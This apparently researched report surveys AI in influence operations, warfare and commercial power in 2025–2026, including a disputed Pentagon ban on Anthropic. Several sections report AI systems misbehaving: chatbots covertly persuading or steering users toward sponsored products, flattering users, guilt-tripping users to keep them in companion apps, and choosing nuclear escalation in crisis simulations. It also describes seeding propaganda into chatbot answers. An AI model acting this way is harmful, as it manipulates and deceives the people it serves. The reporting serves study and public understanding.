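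Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 registered voters from three American states. They built a chatbot with the usual features, which participants used for four weeks. They then randomly assigned some participants to a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. For eight weeks, this version raised the subject whenever it fitted naturally into a conversation. Everyone else kept the ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view.

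Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, hidden persuasion shifted opinion by 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted it by 21. The 1-point estimate is also compatible with no effect.

Participants saw little of the hidden argument. The researchers paid them to hold at least ten conversations a week and, when few came across the argument, added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot. Even so, 40 percent of the group never encountered a mention of basic income. When the chatbot did raise the subject, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People who used the chatbot in ways that gave it more chances to make the argument encountered it more than twice as often but did not change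 their minds more.

Timing may explain part of the gap, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately but the hidden arguments' effect up to several weeks later. Among people who had given the chatbot a chance to make its argument within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of receiving the argument was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. But these people were not a random group, so the comparison is only suggestive.

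Participants given the altered chatbot were slightly more likely to call it biased and less willing to recommend it, though they used it as much as the others did. A more forceful chatbot might persuade more people but would be easier to detect. Velez and colleagues did not train their models specifically to persuade, but a determined government could.

The surveys that found large effects therefore measured what happens once someone agrees to a political conversation, but few people have one with a chatbot. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, only about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 were about elections or voting.

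### How many people do real operations reach?

OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for activity that stays on one platform and spreads no further, to 6. An operation reaches Category 4 when mainstream news outlets pick up its material and Category 5 when prominent people amplify it. The ratings for 2026 vary widely:

| Operation | Main use of ChatGPT | Known audience | Rating |
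|---|---|---|---|
| Two Chinese campaigns about American technology | Comments and cartoons | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| International Burke Institute (Russia) | Promotional posts | Few views for most posts; Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers | Low 3 |
| Rybar (Russia) | Posts in several languages | From 57 to over 150,000 views for posts written in one batch | High 3 |
| "No Bell" (pro-Russian, in Africa) | Articles and Facebook posts | 53 articles under one false name; about 3,000 followers for its largest known Facebook page | Low 4 |
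| "Dark Clark" (Russia, in Latin America) | Internal reports | Operators said news outlets had carried their false stories | 5 |

The two Chinese campaigns bear most directly on the AI race. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills and accused the United States of seeking to dominate technology. OpenAI concluded that the data-centre campaign was probably run by a team at a private Chinese company working for provincial governments. OpenAI has an interest in linking opposition to data centres with China, but it also called the debate legitimate and found no sign that the campaign had shifted public opinion.

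Another Chinese operation was much larger and did little better. The ChatGPT user with ties to Chinese law enforcement recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150, or 0.3 percent, received more than 300 shares or comments. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) also describes the user's plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused to help, but the operation apparently went ahead without it. None of the YouTube videos OpenAI found had more than four views.

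A harassment campaign needs to reach only its target, so it can succeed without a large audience. The same user reported that some dissidents had posted less or given up, and that operators had posed as American immigration officials to frighten one of them. OpenAI could not verify all of these claims, but it found online activity that closely matched several of them.

Russian operations have had more success by creating organisations and experts that look real. The International Burke Institute claimed to be an expert community in Israel. OpenAI sampled 36 articles from its website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). Fortune (2026) found the website still online after OpenAI banned the operation's accounts. A ban removes an operation's access to one model, which it may have used for only a small part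 of its work.

Dark Clark is the most successful case by OpenAI's measure and the first at Category 5 it has disrupted. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* announced the discovery of the operation in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators ran a research centre whose Latin American employees apparently did not know they worked for Russians. Much of the centre's output attacked Ukraine, and some tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. In most cases OpenAI did not see the operators use ChatGPT to write propaganda. They mainly used it to write reports to a superior, so AI-written content does not explain the operation's reach.

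Investigators can overestimate an operation's reach. In October 2024 OpenAI gave a Russian operation called Stop News a Category 3 rating, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. Researchers, including the French government agency VIGINUM, later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. OpenAI then found that the operation's YouTube videos averaged about 5,100 views and saw no sign that anyone had shared them.

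Before the American midterm elections on November 3, 2026, people familiar with US intelligence said that Russia had been the most aggressive foreign power online and that China and Iran were also active. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reported in mid-October that these countries were using AI to plan propaganda abroad, but that it was unclear whether they were using the same tactics against the midterms. In *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026), sources said that cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry had weakened. This may have made Americans less likely to find out about foreign influence campaigns.

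### American and allied operations

The United States and its allies run influence operations too. In 2022 the research firm Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory examined a network of fake accounts that had promoted American interests in Central Asia and the Middle East for almost five years. Some accounts used AI-generated faces. Meta, which had removed part of the network, linked it to people associated with the US military. The vast majority of posts received only a handful of likes or shares, and only 19 percent of the accounts had more than 1,000 followers.

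OpenAI's models played a larger part in an Israeli case. Axios reports that a company called STOIC used them in 2024 to write articles and comments for covert campaigns around the world. The New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had paid for one of these campaigns, which targeted American lawmakers. The ministry denied this.

In October 2025 Citizen Lab described more than 50 fake X accounts that used AI-generated material to encourage Iranians to overthrow their government. During Israel's strike on Tehran's Evin prison in June 2025, the accounts spread an AI-generated video that appeared to show the attack. Citizen Lab inferred from the timing and content that the most likely operator was an Israeli government agency or a contractor supervised by one. Some posts had tens of thousands of views, but real users responded little, and the Chinese and Russian operations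 had much the same trouble finding an audience.

### Are there AI swarms?

Most of these operations used AI as a writing tool. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder et al., Science, 2026) warns of more autonomous operations run by "swarms", groups of AI agents that control many fake accounts and pursue a shared goal with little supervision.

Each AI agent in a swarm would keep a lasting identity and remember its earlier conversations. The agents would join real communities, try out different messages and share what worked. Because each would write in its own way, software that looks for identical posts would miss them. Over time they could make a fringe opinion seem widely held. People often judge what is normal by what those around them appear to think, so a swarm might change minds even if no single post was persuasive.

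The closest documented case is a commercial operation that Anthropic exposed in April 2025. Its operators used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for several clients. Claude wrote comments and decided when each account should comment, like or share. The fake accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. People still set the strategy, and Anthropic did not report that the accounts learned from one another as a swarm would.

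In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with links to the state. The documents set out a system, built partly on DeepSeek's technology, to profile individuals and run realistic fake accounts that adapt to their targets. The company had collected information on 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other prominent Americans. GoLaxy denied building a bot network or a profiling tool, and the researchers did not find that it had run a campaign in the United States. The documents do not reliably show how many people the system reached.

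There is good evidence that the parts of a swarm exist, but no public proof of a complete one. That is only weakly reassuring, because a good swarm would look like a crowd of ordinary users. However, real people would still have to notice the fake accounts, and the way those accounts would change minds remains largely untested at scale.

### Putting propaganda into chatbots' answers

Propagandists can also try to reach people through other companies' chatbots. They publish large amounts of material and hope that it will enter a model's training data or appear in a chatbot's web searches. Researchers call this "LLM grooming".

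The best-known suspect is Pravda, a pro-Russian network of about 150 websites that published some 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people visit the sites directly, and one of the English-language sites had about 955 visitors a month. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims 33 percent of the time.

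Alyukov and colleagues (2025), writing in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, found much less. They asked four chatbots about Russian disinformation, and 5 percent of the answers repeated it while 8 percent referred to Pravda sites. The references appeared mostly in answers on subjects that reliable sources had barely covered. They concluded that gaps in the available information explained the problem better than successful grooming.

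The two tests' results differ partly because NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to push and included leading questions. An ordinary user would probably see fewer false answers than NewsGuard did. Neither test shows that the network changed what the models learned in training, since a chatbot that searches the web can find a false article that wasn't in its training data.

On October 20, the day after early voting in the midterms began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated falsehoods from it. The case fits the idea of an information gap, which is especially likely with a new accusation because the propaganda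 may appear before any reliable article about it. Voters may also trust a chatbot's answer more than a stranger's post, though we don't know from this case how many saw the answers or believed them.

### Is distribution the real limit?

Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. They wrote that false stories were already plentiful and most people paid them little attention, so producing more would change little. On this view, propaganda depends mainly on demand and the means of distribution.

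Eady and colleagues (2023) studied Americans who could have seen Twitter posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency during the 2016 election, before the AI boom. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the posts and changes in attitudes or voting. The exposure was also concentrated, with 1 percent of users accounting for 70 percent of it.

In the Rybar case, one user had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different accounts. One got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and another got 57 views on an account with 827. The tweets were produced the same way, so the difference in views almost certainly came from distribution. Six posts are a small sample, but the Chinese unit's 50,000 posts support the same conclusion.

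The sceptics' case is weaker where AI helps an operation reach someone else's audience. An operation can send polished articles by a fake expert to many small news outlets at once, and editors may have little time to check who wrote them. The pro-Russian operation in Africa placed articles under the name of "Dr Manuel Godsin", a supposedly Norwegian-trained academic who does not seem to exist. According to Bot Mutiny, an Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under invented names. Both operations reached readers by deceiving editors, and AI made it easier to keep trying.

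The known cases may also be unrepresentative. Tisler (2026) notes in *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* that threat reports from technology companies and independent monitors show only a small part of what foreign adversaries are doing. OpenAI mostly detects people who use its own models, and careful operators can use models they download instead. Still, a very large campaign would be hard to hide because many people would see it, so the evidence favours the sceptics on mass posting by fake accounts.

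Control of a popular chatbot would solve much of a propagandist's problem of reaching people. If hidden instructions really produced the 1-point shift that Velez and colleagues estimated, they would change the answers of 10,000 of every million users. To change as many answers through open conversations, which had a 21-point effect, a propagandist would have to persuade about 48,000 people to take part. Even a weak effect could therefore matter in a close election if it came through a popular chatbot, although outsiders could detect the manipulation by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers.

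## What military advantage do states expect from AI?

Armed forces hope that AI will find targets faster, guide weapons without an operator, improve planning and supply, and speed up weapons development. They already use it in war for targeting and guidance, but many of the other uses appear mainly in strategy documents.

| What states expect | In use | Being tested | Hoped for |
|---|---|---|---|
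| Faster analysis and targeting | Software that suggests targets for people to approve | AI agents that help manage a battle | Reliable forecasts of crises |
| Autonomous weapons | Automatic air defences; drones that steer themselves to a target a pilot has chosen | Swarms under one controller | Swarms that plan and fight a battle themselves |
| Planning and logistics | Chatbots for staff work | Language models that help run wargames | Agents that plan whole campaigns |
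| Weapons research | Simulation and design software | AI-driven simulations of combat | Weapons within hours of new intelligence |

### Finding targets

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 because its analysts could not watch all the video its drones recorded. The current version, the Maven Smart System, comes mainly from Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar and other data on one map and suggests targets for people to approve. In February 2024 an official at US Central Command told Bloomberg that Maven had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month.

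In 2024, Emelia Probasco of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied the use of Maven by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. She reported that about 20 people with Maven could match a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison rests on exercises without enemy fire. Bloomberg reported the same year that soldiers in the corps recognised a tank correctly 84 percent of the time, while Maven's accuracy was about 60 percent, and less than 30 percent in snow. Newer versions may well do better.

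Israel has used AI targeting on a larger scale in Gaza. Its former military chief Aviv Kochavi said that one system produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 war, whereas analysts had previously found about 50 a year. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. It said officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a person before authorising a strike, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10 percent of cases, which would mean up to 3,700 mistakes on the list. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

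Kochavi's figure shows that software can produce targets quickly, but it does not measure whether the targets were correct or whether destroying them brought Israel closer to its aims.

### Weapons that guide themselves

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person's approval for each one. Ships and air-defence batteries have had automatic modes for decades, because missiles arrive faster than a crew can react.

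Most attack drones in Ukraine have a remote pilot, but jamming often cuts the radio link just before the drone arrives. Some drones therefore carry software that locks on to the target the pilot has chosen and steers the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. These figures don't come from a controlled test, and conditions at the front change quickly. But even half that improvement would mean many more hits for an army that uses thousands of drones a day.

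*The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, an opinion essay (Ferguson, 2026), cites more than 800,000 successful Ukrainian drone strikes in 2025 and 180,000 targets hit in May 2026. These figures are limited evidence of what AI contributes, because they include drones that a person flew all the way to the target. They also come from the Ukrainian side, which has reasons to publicise success.

### The American programme

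The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, set up seven AI projects in a strategy memo on January 9, 2026, and demanded a first demonstration of each within six months. One project, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). Another, GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million staff access to commercial AI models. A third, Open Arsenal, is meant for "turning intel into weapons in hours not years". Software might design a weapon that fast, but people would still have to test and manufacture it.

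The memo also calls for the armed forces to get the newest models within 30 days of public release, and for contracts to allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to accept that term for fully autonomous weapons. In July 2025 the Pentagon had given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Because much of the work under these contracts is classified, outsiders cannot tell how useful the models have been.

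The public record of AI use in military planning and supply is modest. War Room (2026), a journal of the US Army War College, describes seminars that used language models to work out the results of players' moves in a teaching wargame. Armed forces have long hoped that software would predict when equipment will break. In 2022, Congress's auditors found that the US military services had made limited progress, two decades after the Pentagon adopted predictive maintenance as policy.

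### What China's purchasing records show

China's military publishes some of its requests for bids, and *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. The military wanted software to forecast unrest and political tension from news and social media, to help choose targets and to detect American ships and submarines. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

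Most of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. The records leave out classified purchases, and the researchers found no major weapons in them. Contracts are better evidence than requests. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* covers 338 suppliers that won contracts, nearly three-quarters of them firms that reported no state ownership.

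Chinese military units also want language models. Reuters, in a report carried by the Taipei Times (2025), found references to DeepSeek's models in a dozen military tenders from that year and to Alibaba's Qwen in one. The security firm Recorded Future (2025) judged that the military had "likely procured" generative AI for intelligence work. This evidence does not show how well the tools perform. According to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Chinese experts worried about poor military data, weak testing and systems that officers could not trust.

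### How speed could start an unwanted war

Automation can save a force under attack, but it also leaves less time for someone to notice a mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more. He was right, as the satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. A system built to respond within seconds would have left him no time to make that judgment.

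Operators can also trust a system too much to check it, even when they have time. In 2003 American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board found that the system ran largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software. According to Probasco and colleagues, China's military sees AI advice as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. Overtrust could be a particular problem there, because officers who doubt their own judgement seem less likely to overrule a machine.

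Similar systems can also make the same error. Suppose a warning system wrongly reports an attack in one crisis out of 100. Two such systems whose errors are independent would both do so in one crisis out of 10,000. But if they share a model that misreads the same signal, they could both be wrong in one crisis out of 100, and the second report would seem to confirm the first.

These dangers could combine in a crisis:

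1. Country A moves missiles for an exercise.
2. Country B's software classifies the move as preparation for an attack and recommends that B disperse its own missiles.
3. B's officers have a few minutes to decide. The software has usually been right, so they agree.
4. A's software detects the dispersal and reports that B is preparing to strike.

No public case shows AI starting a war in this way. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Even so, the danger in this example comes from the advice given to people who still make every decision.

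### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models each play eight imaginary countries over 14 simulated days, to learn what advice such models might give. All five tended to escalate, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a longer contest between newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear superpowers in 21 crises. In every turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action from 30 options, which ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had the accident knew about it. The table shows how often each model went at least this far in a game:

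| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | Once, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | Twice, after accidents |

At least one side used tactical weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender. Nuclear moves made an opponent back down only 25 percent of the time.

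GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole increase. A deadline also set when a losing side would lose for good, which is different from having less time to think, so the result is only indirect evidence about the danger of faster decisions.

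*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found far less nuclear use. The researchers gave eight models 151 scenarios in many versions and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent of answers.

The two studies' results differ partly because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games, which contained about 31 choices on average. If a player used nuclear weapons in 2 percent of its choices, and each choice were independent, 47 percent of games of that length would include at least one nuclear strike. The rest of the difference may come from opponents who hit back and from scenarios that made losing look disastrous.

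Jensen and colleagues also found that the models' answers were inconsistent. When they asked the same question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of the escalation cases. In 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. Models also chose a nuclear option 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea but 10 percent when advising the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in doctrine.

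Instructions and settings can change the results a great deal. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated Rivera's game with one small model. Its escalation score fell by 57 percent when they told it to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted, and by 48 percent when they made its output less random. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) found that models avoided war until the researchers told one side to settle a border dispute on its own terms. The models then used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so this result is tentative and needs a larger experiment.

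These studies contain little evidence about whether people would do better. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with American students in four crisis simulations. The closest model chose the same action as the students 54 percent of the time in the first round. In the second round, agreement ranged from 16 to 33 percent. The models agreed with each other only slightly more than with the students, so the study only weakly supports the fear that different models will share the same errors. Jensen and colleagues likewise found that 27 of the 28 pairs of models they compared differed significantly in escalation. Shared errors seem more likely where many offices rely on one model.

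Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that such games show how language models behave but very little about how people would fight a nuclear war. They suspect that models escalate because the models learned from books on deterrence, which contain many threats and little advice on accepting defeat. Leaders also talk more aggressively in public than in private, and models learn mostly from what is public.

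This is a good objection to treating the nuclear rates as forecasts. League and Dawson accept much of it, but reply that officials will increasingly make decisions with AI, so the models' behaviour will affect real command decisions. The experiments give reasons to distrust a single answer from a model in a crisis, but they don't measure how often a commander would follow it.

### Does a lead in models become a lead on the battlefield?

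The military advantage from a new AI model depends on how quickly a force adopts it. American models were roughly three months ahead of China's in late 2026, so a force that takes a year to adopt a new one could end up using older AI than its rival. The Pentagon would avoid this problem if it met its 30-day target for adopting new models. But Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) notes that the department's AI strategy memo was its third in four years, and that it repeated a four-year-old goal of making military data centrally available.

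The United States has an advantage over China in combat data and experience. Ferguson points out that China has not fought a war since 1979 and so lacks combat data, while the United States has decades of it and Ukraine collects more every day. China might get some from Russia or by hacking, and simulations may make up for some of what it still lacks, but they can repeat their designers' mistakes about how an enemy behaves.

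China has the advantage in drone production. Ferguson expects Chinese manufacturers to make 8 to 15 million drones in 2026 and Ukraine to make 10 million, while the Pentagon has planned for 300,000 by 2027. Most Chinese drones are civilian products, but in a long war the factories and suppliers could matter more than the drones already in stock.

Ferguson sees the 2026 war with Iran as proof of what happens without such production. He argues that the United States, with the world's most advanced AI industry, "lost a war it should have won" because it lacked large drone and anti-drone forces guided by AI. If he is right about the cause, a lead in AI models was not enough to win. But he does not separate the effect of lacking AI from the effect of lacking drones, and nobody can test his claim that tens of thousands of drones a day would have changed the outcome. His argument that AI favours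 major powers is also hard to check, because he blames incompetence when Russia and the United States do badly against smaller ones.

The strongest argument for software is the drone guidance that Bondar described. If 15 percent of drones hit, an army needs nearly seven for each target. If 75 percent hit, it needs fewer than two. Good software could therefore help as much as making five times as many drones. But this software is small enough to run on a chip inside a cheap drone and has little to do with a lead in frontier models. That lead probably matters more in hacking and codebreaking, which don't require manufacturing weapons.

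Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment...*, distinguishes the race to build the best models from the races to spread AI and find uses for it, in which China and smaller countries are better placed. Evidence from Ukraine fits that view. In a drone war, a few months' lead in models seems to matter less than adopting new software quickly and building enough weapons to use it.

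Better evidence could change this judgement. Armed forces could give similar units the same drones but different software, or run the same exercise with a new model and one from a year earlier. If results improved with each generation of frontier models, the American lead in those models would be a large military advantage. If results depended mainly on the number of drones, the training of crews and the speed of repairs, China could have the advantage in combat even with less capable models.

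## What do companies want from these uses, and can they refuse a government?

Companies write most of the software that governments use to watch, hack and fight, and they use similar technology on their own customers and staff. A police force will spend money with no financial return to find the few people it considers a threat, while a company wants revenue, which it often gets by earning slightly more from each of millions of people. It collects personal data to sell or to predict what people will pay, and it competes for their attention to sell advertising or subscriptions. Governments are also large customers.

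A company can't arrest anyone, and its customers can leave. But a government can obtain the data a company collects for profit and use it for other purposes.

### Personal data, prices and work

In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of recording drivers' precise location, as often as every three seconds, and selling it along with records of speeding and hard braking. Some of the data went to agencies whose reports insurers use to set premiums. General Motors settled and agreed not to give such data to those agencies for five years.

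Foreign governments can buy from the same market. In 2023 researchers at Duke University bought records on thousands of American service members from data brokers for as little as 12 cents each. The records included home addresses and health conditions, and the brokers did little to check who was buying. Since April 2025 a Justice Department rule has restricted bulk sales of Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia and four other countries, though a buyer can still conceal its identity by buying through a company in another country.

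Companies can also use personal data to charge each customer a different price. The FTC reported in January 2025 that firms selling pricing tools had at least 250 clients, and that the tools could draw on details as small as a shopper's mouse movements. The economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra (2023) had the recruitment site ZipRecruiter offer random prices to new business customers, then trained a model on the results and tested its predictions in a second experiment. They estimated that, compared with the best single price, personalised prices would raise profits by 19 percent and reduce customers' total gain (the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they paid) by 23 percent. More than 60 percent of customers would still pay less, while the minority whom the model identified as willing to pay more would be charged more.

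It is harder to show that shops personalise prices for ordinary consumers. In late 2025 Consumer Reports and the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative had more than 400 volunteers put identical groceries in their Instacart baskets at the same time. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price, and the highest was up to 23 percent above the lowest. Instacart said it had varied the prices at random and had not used personal data, and it soon ended the tests. The results show that a company can charge shoppers different prices without their noticing, but not that Instacart chose the prices to fit each person.

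At work, people have less freedom to leave. In December 2023 France's data protection authority fined Amazon's French warehouse company for monitoring staff too closely. Handheld scanners had flagged workers who were inactive for ten minutes, or who scanned items suspiciously fast. Employers may gain less from monitoring than they expect. Daniel Ravid and colleagues (2022) combined 94 samples covering about 23,000 workers and found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance, but monitored workers were slightly more stressed. Most of that research predates language models, which can read every email and summarise every call.

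### Keeping users talking, and selling to them

A chatbot company that depends on subscriptions or advertising benefits when users return, and flattery is one way to bring them back. Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In their experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers more highly and were more inclined to use it again. A company that trains its models on users' ratings can therefore make them more flattering without intending to.

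Some companion apps go further and pressure users to stay when they say goodbye. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps and found that the chatbot answered more than a third with emotional pressure, such as making the user feel guilty about leaving. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed more out of curiosity and anger than enjoyment. The replies also made people more likely to say they would give up the app, so companies that care about future revenue have some reason to avoid them.

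OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. The company says it labels the ads, keeps them separate from answers and does not let them influence what ChatGPT writes. An experiment by Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro (2026) suggests why that promise matters. About 2,000 people chose an electronic book through either an ordinary search page or a chatbot, and the researchers had secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 22 percent of the time, little more than chance, when the search page ranked those books higher, and 61 percent of the time when the chatbot argued for them. Most people did not notice the steering, and adding a "sponsored" label did not clearly reduce it.

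That effect is far larger than the one-point shift Velez and colleagues found from hidden political persuasion. The book buyers had asked for advice and probably started without a strong preference. The experiment measures what a company could do with a chatbot's recommendations, and OpenAI says it doesn't do this. Outsiders could test that claim only if they knew which advertisers were paying.

### Selling surveillance and hacking tools

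Some companies sell mainly to governments. Between 2018 and 2020, NSO Group, the maker of Pegasus, charged European governments about $7 million for the ability to hack 15 phones at once, according to testimony in WhatsApp's lawsuit against it. In May 2025 an American jury ordered NSO to pay about $168 million for hacking some 1,400 WhatsApp users. The judge later cut this to about $4 million but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again.

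Commercial surveillance firms let governments buy skills they could not develop themselves. Google's security researchers identified who exploited 34 of the software flaws that attackers used in 2024 before a fix existed. Customers of these firms exploited eight of the 34, and hackers linked to the Chinese state exploited five.

Spyware makers sometimes refuse a government. NSO told the court that it had cut off ten customers for abusing Pegasus. Its rival Paragon stopped supplying Italy in 2025 after WhatsApp warned a journalist and several migrant-rescue activists that Paragon's spyware had targeted them. Paragon said it left because Italy declined its offer to find out whether the journalist had been hacked. Italian officials said they rejected the offer on security grounds. These refusals came after the alleged abuse, and in Paragon's case after it had become public. A government that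 is refused can also buy spyware from another company. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, has traced 561 spyware companies, investors and related parties in 46 countries.

### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's two refusals

The best-documented refusal by an AI company began in the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to put Anthropic's Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

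Anthropic was not objecting to military work. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and by January 2026 the company's terms already allowed them to use it for offensive hacking and for analysing foreign intelligence. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes close ties between the military and its four main AI suppliers, including Anthropic.

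On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would treat Claude as a danger to national security, declaring the company a supply-chain risk and cutting it off from the government. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct companies' output, to make Anthropic provide it without the limits.

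Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred all military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. According to *The Pentagon Has Officially Blacklisted Anthropic. Here's Why* (Urwin, 2026), the government had previously used this designation only for companies from hostile countries, such as China's Huawei.

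Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified work. It said the agreement ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, the two uses Anthropic had refused. OpenAI argued that its safeguards were stronger than a usage policy because its models would run only in the cloud, where the military could not build them directly into weapons, and its own security-cleared staff would stay involved. In a leaked message to employees, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the company had rushed the deal.

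### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | DC Circuit, an appeals court |
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement law (section 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | March 26: suspended the measures | April 8: refused to suspend the designation |
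| Main ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |

Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Her March injunction had already blocked the order to defence contractors, and in August she ruled that no law had allowed Hegseth to issue it. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his powers and stressed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

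The Pentagon's evidence was thin. Its reasons came from a four-page memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government later dropped this argument because Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once the military is running it. It argued instead that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged update. Two days after writing that the company was an unacceptable threat, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" on a new contract.

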